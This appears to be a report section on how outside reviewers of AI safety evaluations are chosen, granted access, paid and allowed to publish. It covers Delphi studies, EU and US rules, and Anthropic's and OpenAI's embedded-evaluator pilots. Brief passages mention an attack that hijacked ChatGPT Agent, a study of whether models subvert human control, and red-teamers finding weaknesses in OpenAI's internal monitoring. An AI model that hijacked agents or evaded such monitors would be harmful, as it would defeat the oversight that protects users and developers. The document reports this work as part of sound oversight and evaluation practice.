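In 2022, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini published *Who Audits the Auditors?*, an early attempt to map the whole field of algorithmic auditing. They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations, collected 152 anonymous survey responses and interviewed ten leading figures. Among other things, they recommended disclosing the main findings of audits so that peers could review them, and directly involving the people a system is most likely to harm.

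The survey came out before ChatGPT, when auditors were mostly concerned with systems that make decisions about people, such as hiring tools. A hiring tool clearly affects job applicants, but it is less clear whom an evaluator should involve in a test like Larch's. The concern about disclosure remains more relevant, as the conflict-of-interest scores in *Audit Cards* show.

The Evals-Consensus project has since tried to find out which practices the people who evaluate AI would accept as common rules. It used a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey in rounds and see the group's earlier answers before they answer again, so they can change their minds without having to argue with a senior colleague in a meeting. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes the project as, in effect, a protocol registered in advance, with participants from governance,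 policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice. Organisers who register their rules in advance can't lower the threshold for accepting a practice after they have seen which ones fell short.

The study's 121 participants, in four groups, agreed on 27 of 32 proposed practices. The resulting guidance, which also followed a public consultation, covers how to construct, document, maintain, use and report evaluations. The AI Evaluation Digest takes the signatures on an accompanying public statement as a sign of support across sectors. That is reasonable, although the signatures can't show how many people read the statement and declined to sign.

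People could also volunteer for the study. Those who think evaluation needs shared rules are more likely to volunteer than those who think such rules are premature, so the panel may have been more favourable to shared rules than the profession at large. An earlier survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), found broad agreement among experts on what AI companies should do, and it raised a similar concern. The Unjournal's *Unjournal evaluation of towards best practices in AGI safety* reports that two reviewers rated the survey highly but questioned how representative its respondents were. They also noted that agreeing with a practice in the abstract is different from carrying it out. Almost anyone will agree that a developer should document its tests, but people might disagree more about whether Larch's developer should hand over the logs of all 18 refusals before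 the launch.

### How the make-up of a panel can decide which practices pass

Labs, auditors and government bodies don't have the same interests, and where they split, the result can depend on how many of each took part. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a practice passes if 75% of the panel supports it, and the practice in question is to give outside reviewers the full logs of every test. Among developers' staff, 40% support it, compared with 90% of auditors, academics and officials. If d is the share of developers' staff on the panel, overall support is

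0.4d + 0.9(1 − d) = 0.9 − 0.5d

and the practice passes as long as d is no more than 30%. On a panel of 120 with 30 people from developers, 93 would vote in favour, or 77.5%. With 50 people from developers, only 83 would, or 69%. The practice would pass in the first case and fail in the second, though the opinions within each group are exactly the same.

Having more developers' staff on a panel can also help a rule pass. Suppose 90% of developers' staff but only 60% of everyone else support a rule that lets developers check a report for confidential information before publication. The rule would pass only if developers' staff made up at least half the panel.

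Giving every group equal weight means that the result no longer depends on how many people each group has on the panel, but it does depend on how the organisers define the groups. If developers, auditors, academics and officials each count for a quarter, support for handing over the logs is 77.5% and the practice passes. If the organisers had combined auditors and academics, each of the three groups would count for a third, support would be 73%, and the practice would fail. Requiring every group to reach 75% would give each group a veto. Developers could then block any practice that was inconvenient for them, but a practice that passed would be much more likely to be followed.

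People who drop out between rounds can also change the result. On the panel with 50 people from developers, 37 members opposed handing over the logs. If ten of them skipped the last round, 83 of the remaining 110 members would be in favour, just over 75%. The organisers would then report a consensus because some of the critics had left. A Delphi report should therefore state how many people in each group answered each round.

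A panel's composition matters little for a practice that every group strongly supports. If at least 85% of each group favours writing down how a test was scored, that practice will pass whatever the mix of groups. This is probably true of some of the 27 agreed practices in the Evals-Consensus study. To know which ones, or whether any of the other five would have passed with fewer members from one group, readers would need each practice's results broken down by group.

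Results from small groups can still mislead. If nine out of twelve officials support a practice, that is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 95%. Even that interval assumes the twelve are a random sample of officials, which they would not be. A difference between officials and auditors could easily be due to who had time to answer.

Adan and colleagues' distinction between content authority and framework authority also applies to such a study. Participants who vote on a list of practices, and perhaps suggest wording changes, have content authority, while those who write the list, define the groups and set the threshold have framework authority. A panel could include every kind of expert in the right proportions and still never consider, for example, whether evaluators should pay the local specialists who write their questions, because nobody had put it on the list.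 A public consultation on the draft list can help if people outside the usual circle hear about it in time.

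## Selection criteria in proposals, standards and law

Experts who agree that outsiders should check an evaluation may still disagree about who is qualified to do it. Several proposals, standards and laws now set criteria. Most of these are meant for people who audit companies or run tests, so applying them to reviewers takes some interpretation.

Six of the texts are proposals or voluntary standards. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, consider who should build a test. AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, and SecureBio, a member of the forum, has published how it applies the standard. The Frontier Model Forum covers outside assessments, Brundage and colleagues cover audits, and Homewood and colleagues cover compliance reviews. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations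 for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose rules for licensed bodies that would check AI systems, and summarise American legislation on the subject. The official texts are the EU's AI Act, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, two California laws and one Illinois law.

| Text | Expertise | Independence | Security | Access | Disclosure | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
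| Thurnherr and colleagues | The risk and the test method | Good reason to prevent the harm | Clearance for classified data | As the method requires | Documentation that others can verify | — |
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | — | No funding tied to results; control of methods and analysis | Hazardous details withheld | Enough to judge the model, or a statement that it wasn't | Funding, conflicts, model versions | — |
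| Frontier Model Forum | The risk and evaluation methods | Independent judgement | Secure data handling before access | Minimum necessary | Methods and limitations | Methods |
| Brundage and colleagues | Evaluation, safety, security and governance, plus specialists | No shares for lead auditors; cooling-off periods | Clearance possible at the top level | Increases with each level | Financial ties and contract terms | A broad pool; several countries possible at the top level |
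| Homewood and colleagues | AI, risk management, compliance reviews | Preferably no other paid services | Ability to protect sensitive information | From published documents to technical systems | From nothing to a detailed report | Optional mix of firms |
| Kalkar and colleagues | Evaluation, research methods and the place of use | No preferred finding | Security checks on staff | Set by the evaluator, subject to outside approval | Different reports for different readers | Disciplines; local or affected people where relevant |
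| EU AI Act, scientific panel | AI science or technology | From every AI provider | Confidentiality | Through the Commission | Public declaration of interests | Fair gender and geographic representation |
| EU Code of Practice | The risk and model evaluation | External and independent | Information security | Adequate for the test | Reports go to the EU's AI Office | — |
| California SB 813 | Demonstrated expertise | From the bodies assessed | — | — | Documented methods | — |
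| California AB 1405 | — | Standards for independence | — | — | Standards for transparency | — |
| Illinois SB 315 | Competence | Financial independence from frontier companies | — | — | — | — |

The California and Illinois rows are based on published summaries of the laws, so a dash in those rows means only that the summaries mention no requirement.

The EU's scientific panel is the only body in the table with a legal rule on gender or geography. Elsewhere, diversity usually means a mix of skills or methods, where it is mentioned at all.

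### Matching people to the test

Thurnherr and colleagues say they have nine criteria for deciding which organisations should build a test, but they describe only eight. Four depend on the risk: expertise in it, the sensitivity of the information, the urgency of the test, and whether an organisation has good reason to prevent the harm. The other four depend on the method: the model access it requires, its cost, the technical skills involved, and how easily others can verify the result. They first identify the organisations capable of building a test, then the most suitable of those, considering speed and independence.

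Two of their examples are biological. A test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons may need classified data and deep access to the model, so they assign it to government institutes. A study of whether a model helps people use already public information needs biologists but probably no clearance. They propose that governments fund several outside groups to do this work and perhaps also require companies to build their own tests.

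They warn against overestimating the need for security clearances, and note that people can test troubleshooting ability, for example, without one. The Larch test is of this kind, though a reviewer might still need clearance to compare its questions with what governments know about real weapons programmes.

Their treatment of independence is also useful for reviews. When the most capable candidate has a conflict of interest, they ask whether a public body would notice a bad test, and how quickly. By the same reasoning, ties to Larch's developer matter little when a statistician recalculates the confidence interval, because anyone with the data can check the arithmetic. They matter much more when a virologist declares the questions realistic, since only another virologist could challenge that.

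The criteria are not weighted, so two people could apply them to the same test and choose different organisations. Some of the authors work at Apollo Research or the UK institute, which are among the kinds of organisation they recommend for this work.

### Skills for different kinds of review

Of the uses that the Frontier Model Forum sees for outside assessors, only confirming the developer's own work is review in the sense used here. Confirmation takes three forms, which call for somewhat different people:

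- *Replication* means running the developer's tests again. It needs people who understand AI systems, the risk in question and statistics.
- *Methodology review* examines whether the tests measure the right thing. It needs deep knowledge of both the risk and evaluation methods.
- *Holistic review* follows the reasoning from the results to the safety conclusion. It also needs experience with structured safety arguments.

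Replication would probably have exposed the dollar signs in the Larch test, which nobody could have found by reading the test's design. A methodology reviewer would be more likely to object to the multiple-choice format, and a holistic reviewer to the inference from a score of 54% to "low risk". An organiser who wants all three kinds of objection has to commission all three kinds of review, and may need different people for each.

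According to the Frontier Model Forum, few people combine deep technical knowledge of AI with expertise in biology or security. Two specialists could fill the role together, as long as they talk to each other. The Forum's report has no rule about shares or other financial ties. The Forum recommends that assessors see only the minimum necessary information. This makes sense for security, but the developer would often decide what is necessary, and reviewers are unlikely to ask for logs they don't know exist.

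Homewood and colleagues compare types of firm instead of individuals. They rate six types as high, medium or low on five criteria: expertise in AI, expertise in risk management, expertise in compliance reviews, public reputation, and ability to handle sensitive information. The Big Four accounting firms rate low on AI expertise and high on everything else. AI evaluation firms are the only type that rates high on AI expertise, but they rate low on compliance reviews because they have never done any. An accounting firm and an evaluation firm are the only pair in which at least one firm rates high on each criterion.

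This pair is the middle option in the paper's recommendations. The most thorough option combines an accounting firm with domain experts. It would suit the Larch test better if the evaluation firm had no virologist. But the ratings are the authors' judgements, and the paper acknowledges that using several firms can make it unclear who is accountable.

Homewood and colleagues treat independence separately from the five criteria, suggesting that companies choose a reviewer who doesn't also sell them consulting or model evaluations. This could rule out the accounting firm's obvious partner, an evaluation firm, because such firms gained much of their expertise by testing the same few companies' models.

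### Ties to the developer

AEF-1 mainly covers the conditions evaluators work under, not who they are. As Adan and colleagues describe it, evaluators must at least be free to send the model any query, and ideally have access to its internal workings. They also need enough time and computing power to explore, and control over the evaluation's scope and methods and how the results are presented. SecureBio adds practical details, such as requesting a version of the model without safety training and stating in its report if access was insufficient.

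A team with no relevant skills could meet all these conditions. But readers can check many of them in a published report, while competence is much harder to verify. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* likewise proposes that evaluators disclose potential conflicts of interest. This allows scarce experts with conflicts to take part, but readers must still guess how much a conflict affected the conclusions.

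Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the team disclose any they hold. People who move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, should wait out a cooling-off period first. Audit firms should also avoid depending on one client for a material share of their income, a threshold that other industries often set at 10% or 15%. A firm with equally large clients would need at least seven to keep each under 15%. Because there are few frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher for AI, or that audit firms could find other clients.

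Experts are scarce, so another proposed exception would apply when a long cooling-off period would shut out too many of them. Recent employees could then work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, but not lead the audit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns evaluators who work inside a company, recommends rotating them so that they don't become too familiar with the people they assess. The drawback is that each new reviewer would have to learn how the company's scoring works.

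Kalkar and colleagues worry about non-financial ties between evaluators and developers' staff. Citing Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, they write that the two groups often share social networks and ideas about which AI risks matter, which could lead to an ideological "monoculture". They want evaluators not to prefer any particular finding, while accepting that everyone has views. Testing candidates for this seems very hard. Choosing reviewers from different professional circles is more practical, and this is probably the best argument in any of these texts for institutional diversity.

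They also argue that teams need interviewing skills, knowledge of the setting where people use the system, and sometimes members of the affected community, although they cite a survey in which respondents rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification. One of them, Gabriella Waters, has proposed that accessibility tests include people with disabilities and take place in homes and workplaces. Disability is a demographic characteristic that gives these participants knowledge directly relevant to the test. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they may have an interest in a wider market for such work.

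### Four levels of assurance

How strict the criteria should be depends on how much confidence people want to place in the result. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, each with its own requirements for auditors:

- *Level 1 (limited)*: One organisation or a small team spends a few weeks to a few months on a single system. It discloses conflicts of interest in the usual way and takes most of the company's statements on trust.
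- *Level 2 (moderate)*: Accredited auditors spend months on the work, with subcontractors for fields such as biosafety. They see internal documents and samples of test logs, and rerun some of the company's tests. Cooling-off periods apply, and auditors need varied sources of income.
- *Level 3 (high)*: Several accredited auditors stay for years, with access to everything, and their payment comes from somebody other than the company. An oversight body can inspect their work.
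- *Level 4 (very high)*: Separate teams continuously check for deliberate deception, even in the computing hardware. Governments are probably involved, and auditors may need security clearances.

What reviewers could learn about the Larch test would depend largely on whether they reached level 2. At level 1 they could run their own questions and find that the model did better than reported, but they wouldn't learn why. At level 2 they could compare the logs with the scores for a random sample of the 200 answers. The scoring program lost 14 answers, and any careful person could spot the fault if the sample included one of them. A sample of 20 would include at least one 78% of the time, and a sample of 40 would do so 96% of the time.

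Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2, in the near term, for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-year but thought levels 3 and 4 needed more research. Their very rough cost estimates run from $300,000 for the cheapest level 1 audit to several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

The requirements for independence and security become stricter as the work requires more people. At level 4, an audit may also need representatives of several countries, for example to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Governments rarely give clearances to foreign citizens, so a single team could hardly be both multinational and fully cleared. Each country would probably have to send its own cleared team, and the countries would have to agree on what the teams may tell each other.

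### European rules

Article 68 of the EU's AI Act (2024) provides for a scientific panel of independent experts on general-purpose AI. Members must have scientific or technical expertise in AI, be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and be able to work carefully and objectively. Each member publishes a declaration of interests. The European Commission selects the members and must ensure fair representation by gender and geography. Implementing Regulation 2025/454 contains the detailed rules for the panel.

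The panel can alert the Commission's AI Office to a dangerous model, and the Commission may appoint experts, including panel members, to evaluate a model on its behalf. A balanced panel doesn't guarantee a balanced group for each task. Three members chosen to examine one model could easily be three men from two countries. The focus on AI is also a problem for a test like Larch's, because a virologist who has never worked with AI might not qualify, even if they could find many mistakes in the answer key.

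Developers can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, outside evaluators are adequately qualified if they know the risk in question, have experience evaluating models, have suitable information security, and agree to protect confidential information. These conditions could apply to a team, so a virologist and an AI evaluator might qualify together.

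Signatories to the Code don't need outside evaluators if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call lasting 20 business days. Setting stricter selection criteria therefore makes it easier for a developer to report that nobody suitable applied.

### American state laws

California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law lets a state agency designate independent verification organisations that demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods", as Kalkar and colleagues quote it. Developers do not have to hire a designated organisation; Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January.

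The companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. CIO Dive reports that the registry comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. A 2025 draft on LegiPlex defined auditors to include both individuals and companies, which would have let a virologist register alone.

An earlier version of SB 813 covered audits of compliance with state law and assessments against an advanced safety standard, according to a California State Assembly analysis. If the final law is similar, a designated organisation might examine how Larch's developer scored refusals only if a safety standard dealt with that question. Compliance reviews have the same limit, and choosing reviewers well wouldn't remove it.

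Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits of how they assess catastrophic risks, starting in 2028. Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" from frontier companies. Kalkar and colleagues found no authority in the law that designates auditors, so developers may well be the first to decide who is competent.

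Connecticut has a pilot programme for up to five verification organisations. An Ohio bill would let the state revoke an organisation's licence if it lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. The federal FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would have the Department of Commerce license the organisations that carry out twice-yearly assessments of the largest developers. Kalkar and colleagues' summary of eight laws and bills, which runs to October 2026, lists no requirement for demographic or geographic diversity.

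### Choosing a panel for the biology test

Suppose an oversight body has three weeks to review the Larch test and six people apply. The applicants are invented, and so are the faults each would notice:

- *Nina* is a virologist at a government institute. She has a security clearance and helped to write the institute's own test of Larch. She would notice the wrong answers in the key, and that the developer compared Larch with experts although it was worried about beginners.
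- *Omar* worked on tests for the developer until eight months ago, before it built Larch, and owns shares that he can't sell yet. He would notice that refusals counted as wrong answers and that the scoring program had lost some answers.
- *Inês* is a virologist in Brazil with no clearance and no experience of AI. She would notice the wrong answers in the key.
- *Paul* is a university statistician who uses free computing time from the developer. He would notice the missing confidence interval and the lost answers.
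- *Ruth* works for a small evaluation firm that earns 40% of its income from the developer. She would notice the problem with refusals and the comparison with experts.
- *Grace* is a community health worker with no training in virology or statistics. The developer's risk assessment assumes that clinics would report an outbreak within a week, and she would notice that clinics like hers would take a month.

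The table applies some of the rules to them. The official texts use general terms, so these are plausible readings and not legal rulings.

| Applicant | EU scientific panel | Illinois: competent and financially independent | Lead auditor under Brundage and colleagues | Clearance required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | No, because of his shares | No, because of his shares | No, because of his shares | No |
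| Inês | No, not an AI expert | Perhaps | No, lacks experience of AI evaluation | No |
| Paul | Doubtful, because of the computing time | Doubtful, because of the computing time | Doubtful, because of the computing time | No |
| Ruth | No, because of her firm's income | No, because of her firm's income | No, because of her firm's income | No |
| Grace | No, not an AI expert | Perhaps not | No, lacks experience of AI evaluation | No |

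If reviewers must hold a clearance, only Nina qualifies, and she would notice two of the six faults. A rule against financial ties would exclude Omar and Ruth, the only people who would notice the refusals. Unless the refusals are corrected for, Larch still scores below the virologists, so a panel with no financial ties could endorse the wrong comparison.

Four people would be enough to find all six faults. The panel would need Paul to notice the missing confidence interval and Grace to notice the mistaken assumption about clinics, since nobody else would. The other two members could be Nina and Omar, Nina and Ruth, or Inês and Ruth. The best panels of three would each miss one fault. For example, Nina, Paul and Omar would miss the assumption about clinics, while Nina, Paul and Grace would miss the refusals.

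The organiser can avoid some of these conflicts by setting restrictions for each task instead of for the whole panel. Nina could lead the review and be the only one to read classified material. Omar could explain how the developer scores refusals, disclose his shares and have no say in the conclusion, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for recent employees. Telling him to sell his shares may not work. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that people who come from AI companies usually can't cash out their shares for some time. Paul could use another source of computing time, though he might still worry about losing the developer's support for his other work.

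Grace wouldn't need to see the virology questions to challenge the assumption about clinics. She could also help decide how much risk is acceptable, though only on her own behalf. If the organiser offered her a seat and asked her to check the answer key, she could contribute little, and others might wrongly conclude that including her was a mistake.

There is a good case for adding Inês as a fifth member, even though she finds nothing that Nina would miss. Nina helped write a competing test and may favour its approach, so a second virologist could challenge her. Export controls might prevent Inês from seeing some of the material, but most troubleshooting questions are probably not classified. She would also add some geographic diversity, though that isn't why she is useful in this example.

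Dividing the work can leave points unexamined, as may have happened in the review of DeepMind's safety case. Here, some members also wouldn't be allowed to read what others had read, so somebody would have to check whether Nina's classified material contradicted an assumption Paul or Grace had made.

The organiser could also look for a seventh candidate who knows how developers score refusals and has no financial ties. The difficulty is that each requirement shrinks an already small field. Take 300 specialist evaluators, in line with Brundage and colleagues' estimate of a few hundred. If one in ten knows virology, 30 remain. If half of those have no ties to the developer, a third of the rest have clearance, and half of those are free in the next three weeks, only two or three people are left. Without the clearance requirement there would be seven or eight. (Only the 300 has any basis in evidence.)

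### Quotas, accreditation and open calls

Quotas are one way to stop organisers from always appointing people they already know. Compliance is easy to check, and some people may trust a panel more if its members aren't all from the same country or all the same sex. A quota can also cover institutional background, for example by requiring at least one reviewer who has never worked for an AI company. This would address the "monoculture" problem more directly than a gender quota.

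Percentage quotas are imprecise on small panels. If at least 40% of members must be women, a panel of 60 needs 24, but a panel of three needs two, or 67%. Quotas are also harder to meet when few people qualify. If only five people meet all the other requirements and women make up 30% of the profession, there is a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that none of the five is a woman. The organiser would then have to relax another requirement or leave a seat empty. Applying the quota to all the panels appointed in a year, taken together, would avoid most of these problems, because 20 panels of three have 60 seats in total.

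Forum AI, which supplies expert evaluators, argues in *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* that a "perfectly balanced nose count" can get in the way of finding independent thinkers who understand other perspectives. It prefers people with public reputations, because they have more to lose if they give in to pressure. It is plausible that reputation makes evaluators more independent, but less plausible that it makes their evaluations better, given the poor record of high-ranking journal reviewers. Famous experts also tend to come from the same few institutions, which a quota might help correct.

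Accreditation would mean that organisers didn't have to judge every candidate from scratch. Brundage and colleagues want a programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialities, so that a reviewer could qualify for virology alone, and an oversight body that can withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. The usual objection is that accreditation favours established organisations, which can afford the process and often help to write the standards, as SecureBio did with AEF-1. Standards may also become outdated before a new group has finished qualifying.

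The requirements for accreditation matter a lot, because credentials barely predicted the quality of journal reviews. Kalkar and colleagues propose independent proficiency tests, in which evaluators show, among other things, that they recognise when evidence doesn't support a conclusion. The test could be a report with planted faults, as in the *BMJ* trial, but it would need enough faults to distinguish good reviewers from weak ones. Suppose a good reviewer finds half the faults on average, a weak one finds 30%, and the pass mark is 40%. With ten faults, 35% of weak reviewers would pass and 17% of good ones would fail. With 40 faults, these figures would drop to about 12% and 8%. Passing would still only show that someone was good at finding the kinds of fault the examiners had thought of.

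Open calls can reach people like Inês and Grace, whom an organiser in the AI field probably wouldn't know. But anyone who reads the call learns that the developer is about to test or release a model, and people with flexible jobs are more likely to apply. A call is also slow. Twenty business days is four weeks, longer than the three weeks METR took for its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report.

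An organiser could avoid the delay by holding an open call once a year for a standing pool and choosing reviewers from it as needed. Applicants could do a trial review and declare their financial ties when they apply, and those who wanted a clearance could start the process months before it was needed. The organiser would still have to check for new conflicts before each review, because a reviewer might have applied for a job at the developer after joining the pool.

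## How outside reviewers get access, pay and the right to publish

Reviewers also need access to the evidence, money to cover their time and permission to publish. The terms can exclude people who meet every selection criterion. For example, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio narrowed the scope of its assessment and got only four days. According to AEF-1, the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

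Short windows favour large organisations. Five people can do 20 person-days of work in four days if it divides neatly, but a single virologist can't. Inês and Grace, two of the applicants in the last section's example, would also have needed leave from their jobs at very short notice.

Outsiders take part in four main ways, and each has its own terms.

| | Invited assessment | Government testing | Embedded evaluators | Open participation |
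|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewers | The developer | The government, but the developer agrees to give access | The developer, sometimes down to individual staff | People choose themselves, except in private bounties |
| What they see | Unreleased models, sometimes internal documents | Models before and after release | Internal models, records and some employees | Released models and published reports |
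| Who pays | The developer or donors | Taxpayers | The developer or donors | Mostly the volunteers themselves |
| Who may publish | The reviewers, after the developer's check or with its permission | The institute, within its agreement with the developer | The reviewers, usually with redactions | Anyone, unless a bounty's rules require secrecy |
| Who is likely to be left out | People the developer doesn't know or who can't start quickly | Foreign citizens and people without clearance | People who can't work on site, and specialists outside AI | People who need payment or unpublished evidence |

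### Invitations from developers

In an invited assessment, the developer approaches an organisation, agrees with it on the scope and a confidentiality contract, and then gives it access to a model for a limited time. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the outside testers of its o3 model. They received early versions and the final release candidates.

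Stan Ventures, a marketing firm, writes on its blog that OpenAI compensates outside assessors with money or subsidised computing time, whatever they find, and that it checks their drafts only for proprietary or risky information. METR accepts free access and computing credits from developers but no payment for risk assessments.

Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the companies' bargaining power. An evaluator that rejects the terms loses access, while the developer can invite another one or release the model without outside testing. Developers therefore mostly invite organisations that they already know and that will accept their conditions.

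### Testing by government institutes

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that the institute would get access to major new models before and after release, and would work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback. The government picks and pays the testers, so they don't depend on the developer for income. But the agreements are voluntary, and a company might make its next model harder to get if the institute embarrassed it.

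One of CAISI's tests is also evidence on disciplinary diversity. In July 2025, its staff examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker, then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time and let them control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

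This attack required expertise in both conventional cybersecurity and AI agents, and the team had both. This is one of the better examples from AI evaluation of specialists finding something together that they might have missed separately. But the account comes from OpenAI, and one person with both skills might have found the same attack.

Many jobs in government testing require citizenship or a security clearance, so Inês probably couldn't apply. People in countries without a well-equipped institute have to rely on other governments, and even members of the international network have had unequal roles.

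### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators work on the developer's premises and use its internal systems. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that they could observe models during training, talk to employees and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments.

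Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against embedding firms that do other significant business with the developer. The objection is sound, because Accenture could lose much more than an evaluation contract if it upset Anthropic. But Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI is a qualification that a reviewer without such clients might lack.

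On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had started to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
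- The top tier adds access like an employee's, with similar publication rights.

METR is in the top tier. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest. The panel looks diverse, but its biology specialists have less access, less freedom to publish and therefore much less authority than its AI specialists. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

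OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had chosen METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of the two OpenAI pilots whose terms are known in most detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | No end date announced | Four months | Six weeks |
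| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be told about substantive talks with others | Pre-approved researchers |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
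| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redactions; OpenAI must confirm what employees said unless Apollo can establish it independently | Redactions; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce's project is the closest of these to review as defined here, because it examines tests that OpenAI has already run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the team's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each member of the team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment. The team will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

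If Larch were in use only inside the company, the ban on publishing results about internal models would prevent reviewers on these terms from telling the public about the lost answers and the refusals they found. They could still tell the board, since the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. The same committee hears disputes that OpenAI's executives haven't settled, so appeals stay within the organisation.

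Apollo Research has negotiated some useful protections. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes terms that bar OpenAI from asking for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and that let Apollo disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the pilot. Readers would then know that evidence was missing, though not whether it was damaging.

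Goodfire's role looks more like a contractor's. It will analyse models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for desired results. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR had proposed.

Critics argue that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to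 deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI controls too much of what the assessors investigate.

The critics seem to be right about the promise, since Transluce itself says the access falls short of an employee's. The pilots still have some value, because three of the projects address fairly specific questions, which a team can answer without reading everybody's messages. But such a team can't notice trouble in a part of the company it wasn't asked about. According to thezvi, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

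Better access also gives reviewers more to read. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people can't audit a whole frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident provides some evidence for this. The three investigators had six days on site and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that the investigators considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

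By December 2026, Anthropic had given one outside team broad access, and OpenAI had signed agreements for narrower pilots. The pilot with Transluce was not due to start until early that month. METR had published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, but it called both external reviews, so they may have relied little on the new access. METR had also reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. It is too early to say whether embedding reviewers finds faults that an ordinary invited assessment would miss.

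### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers. The press identified them as Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three had worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni says he also worked on that investigation.

Balesni and Korbak believe OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he denies sharing the company's intellectual property. He calls OpenAI's stated reason a pretext.

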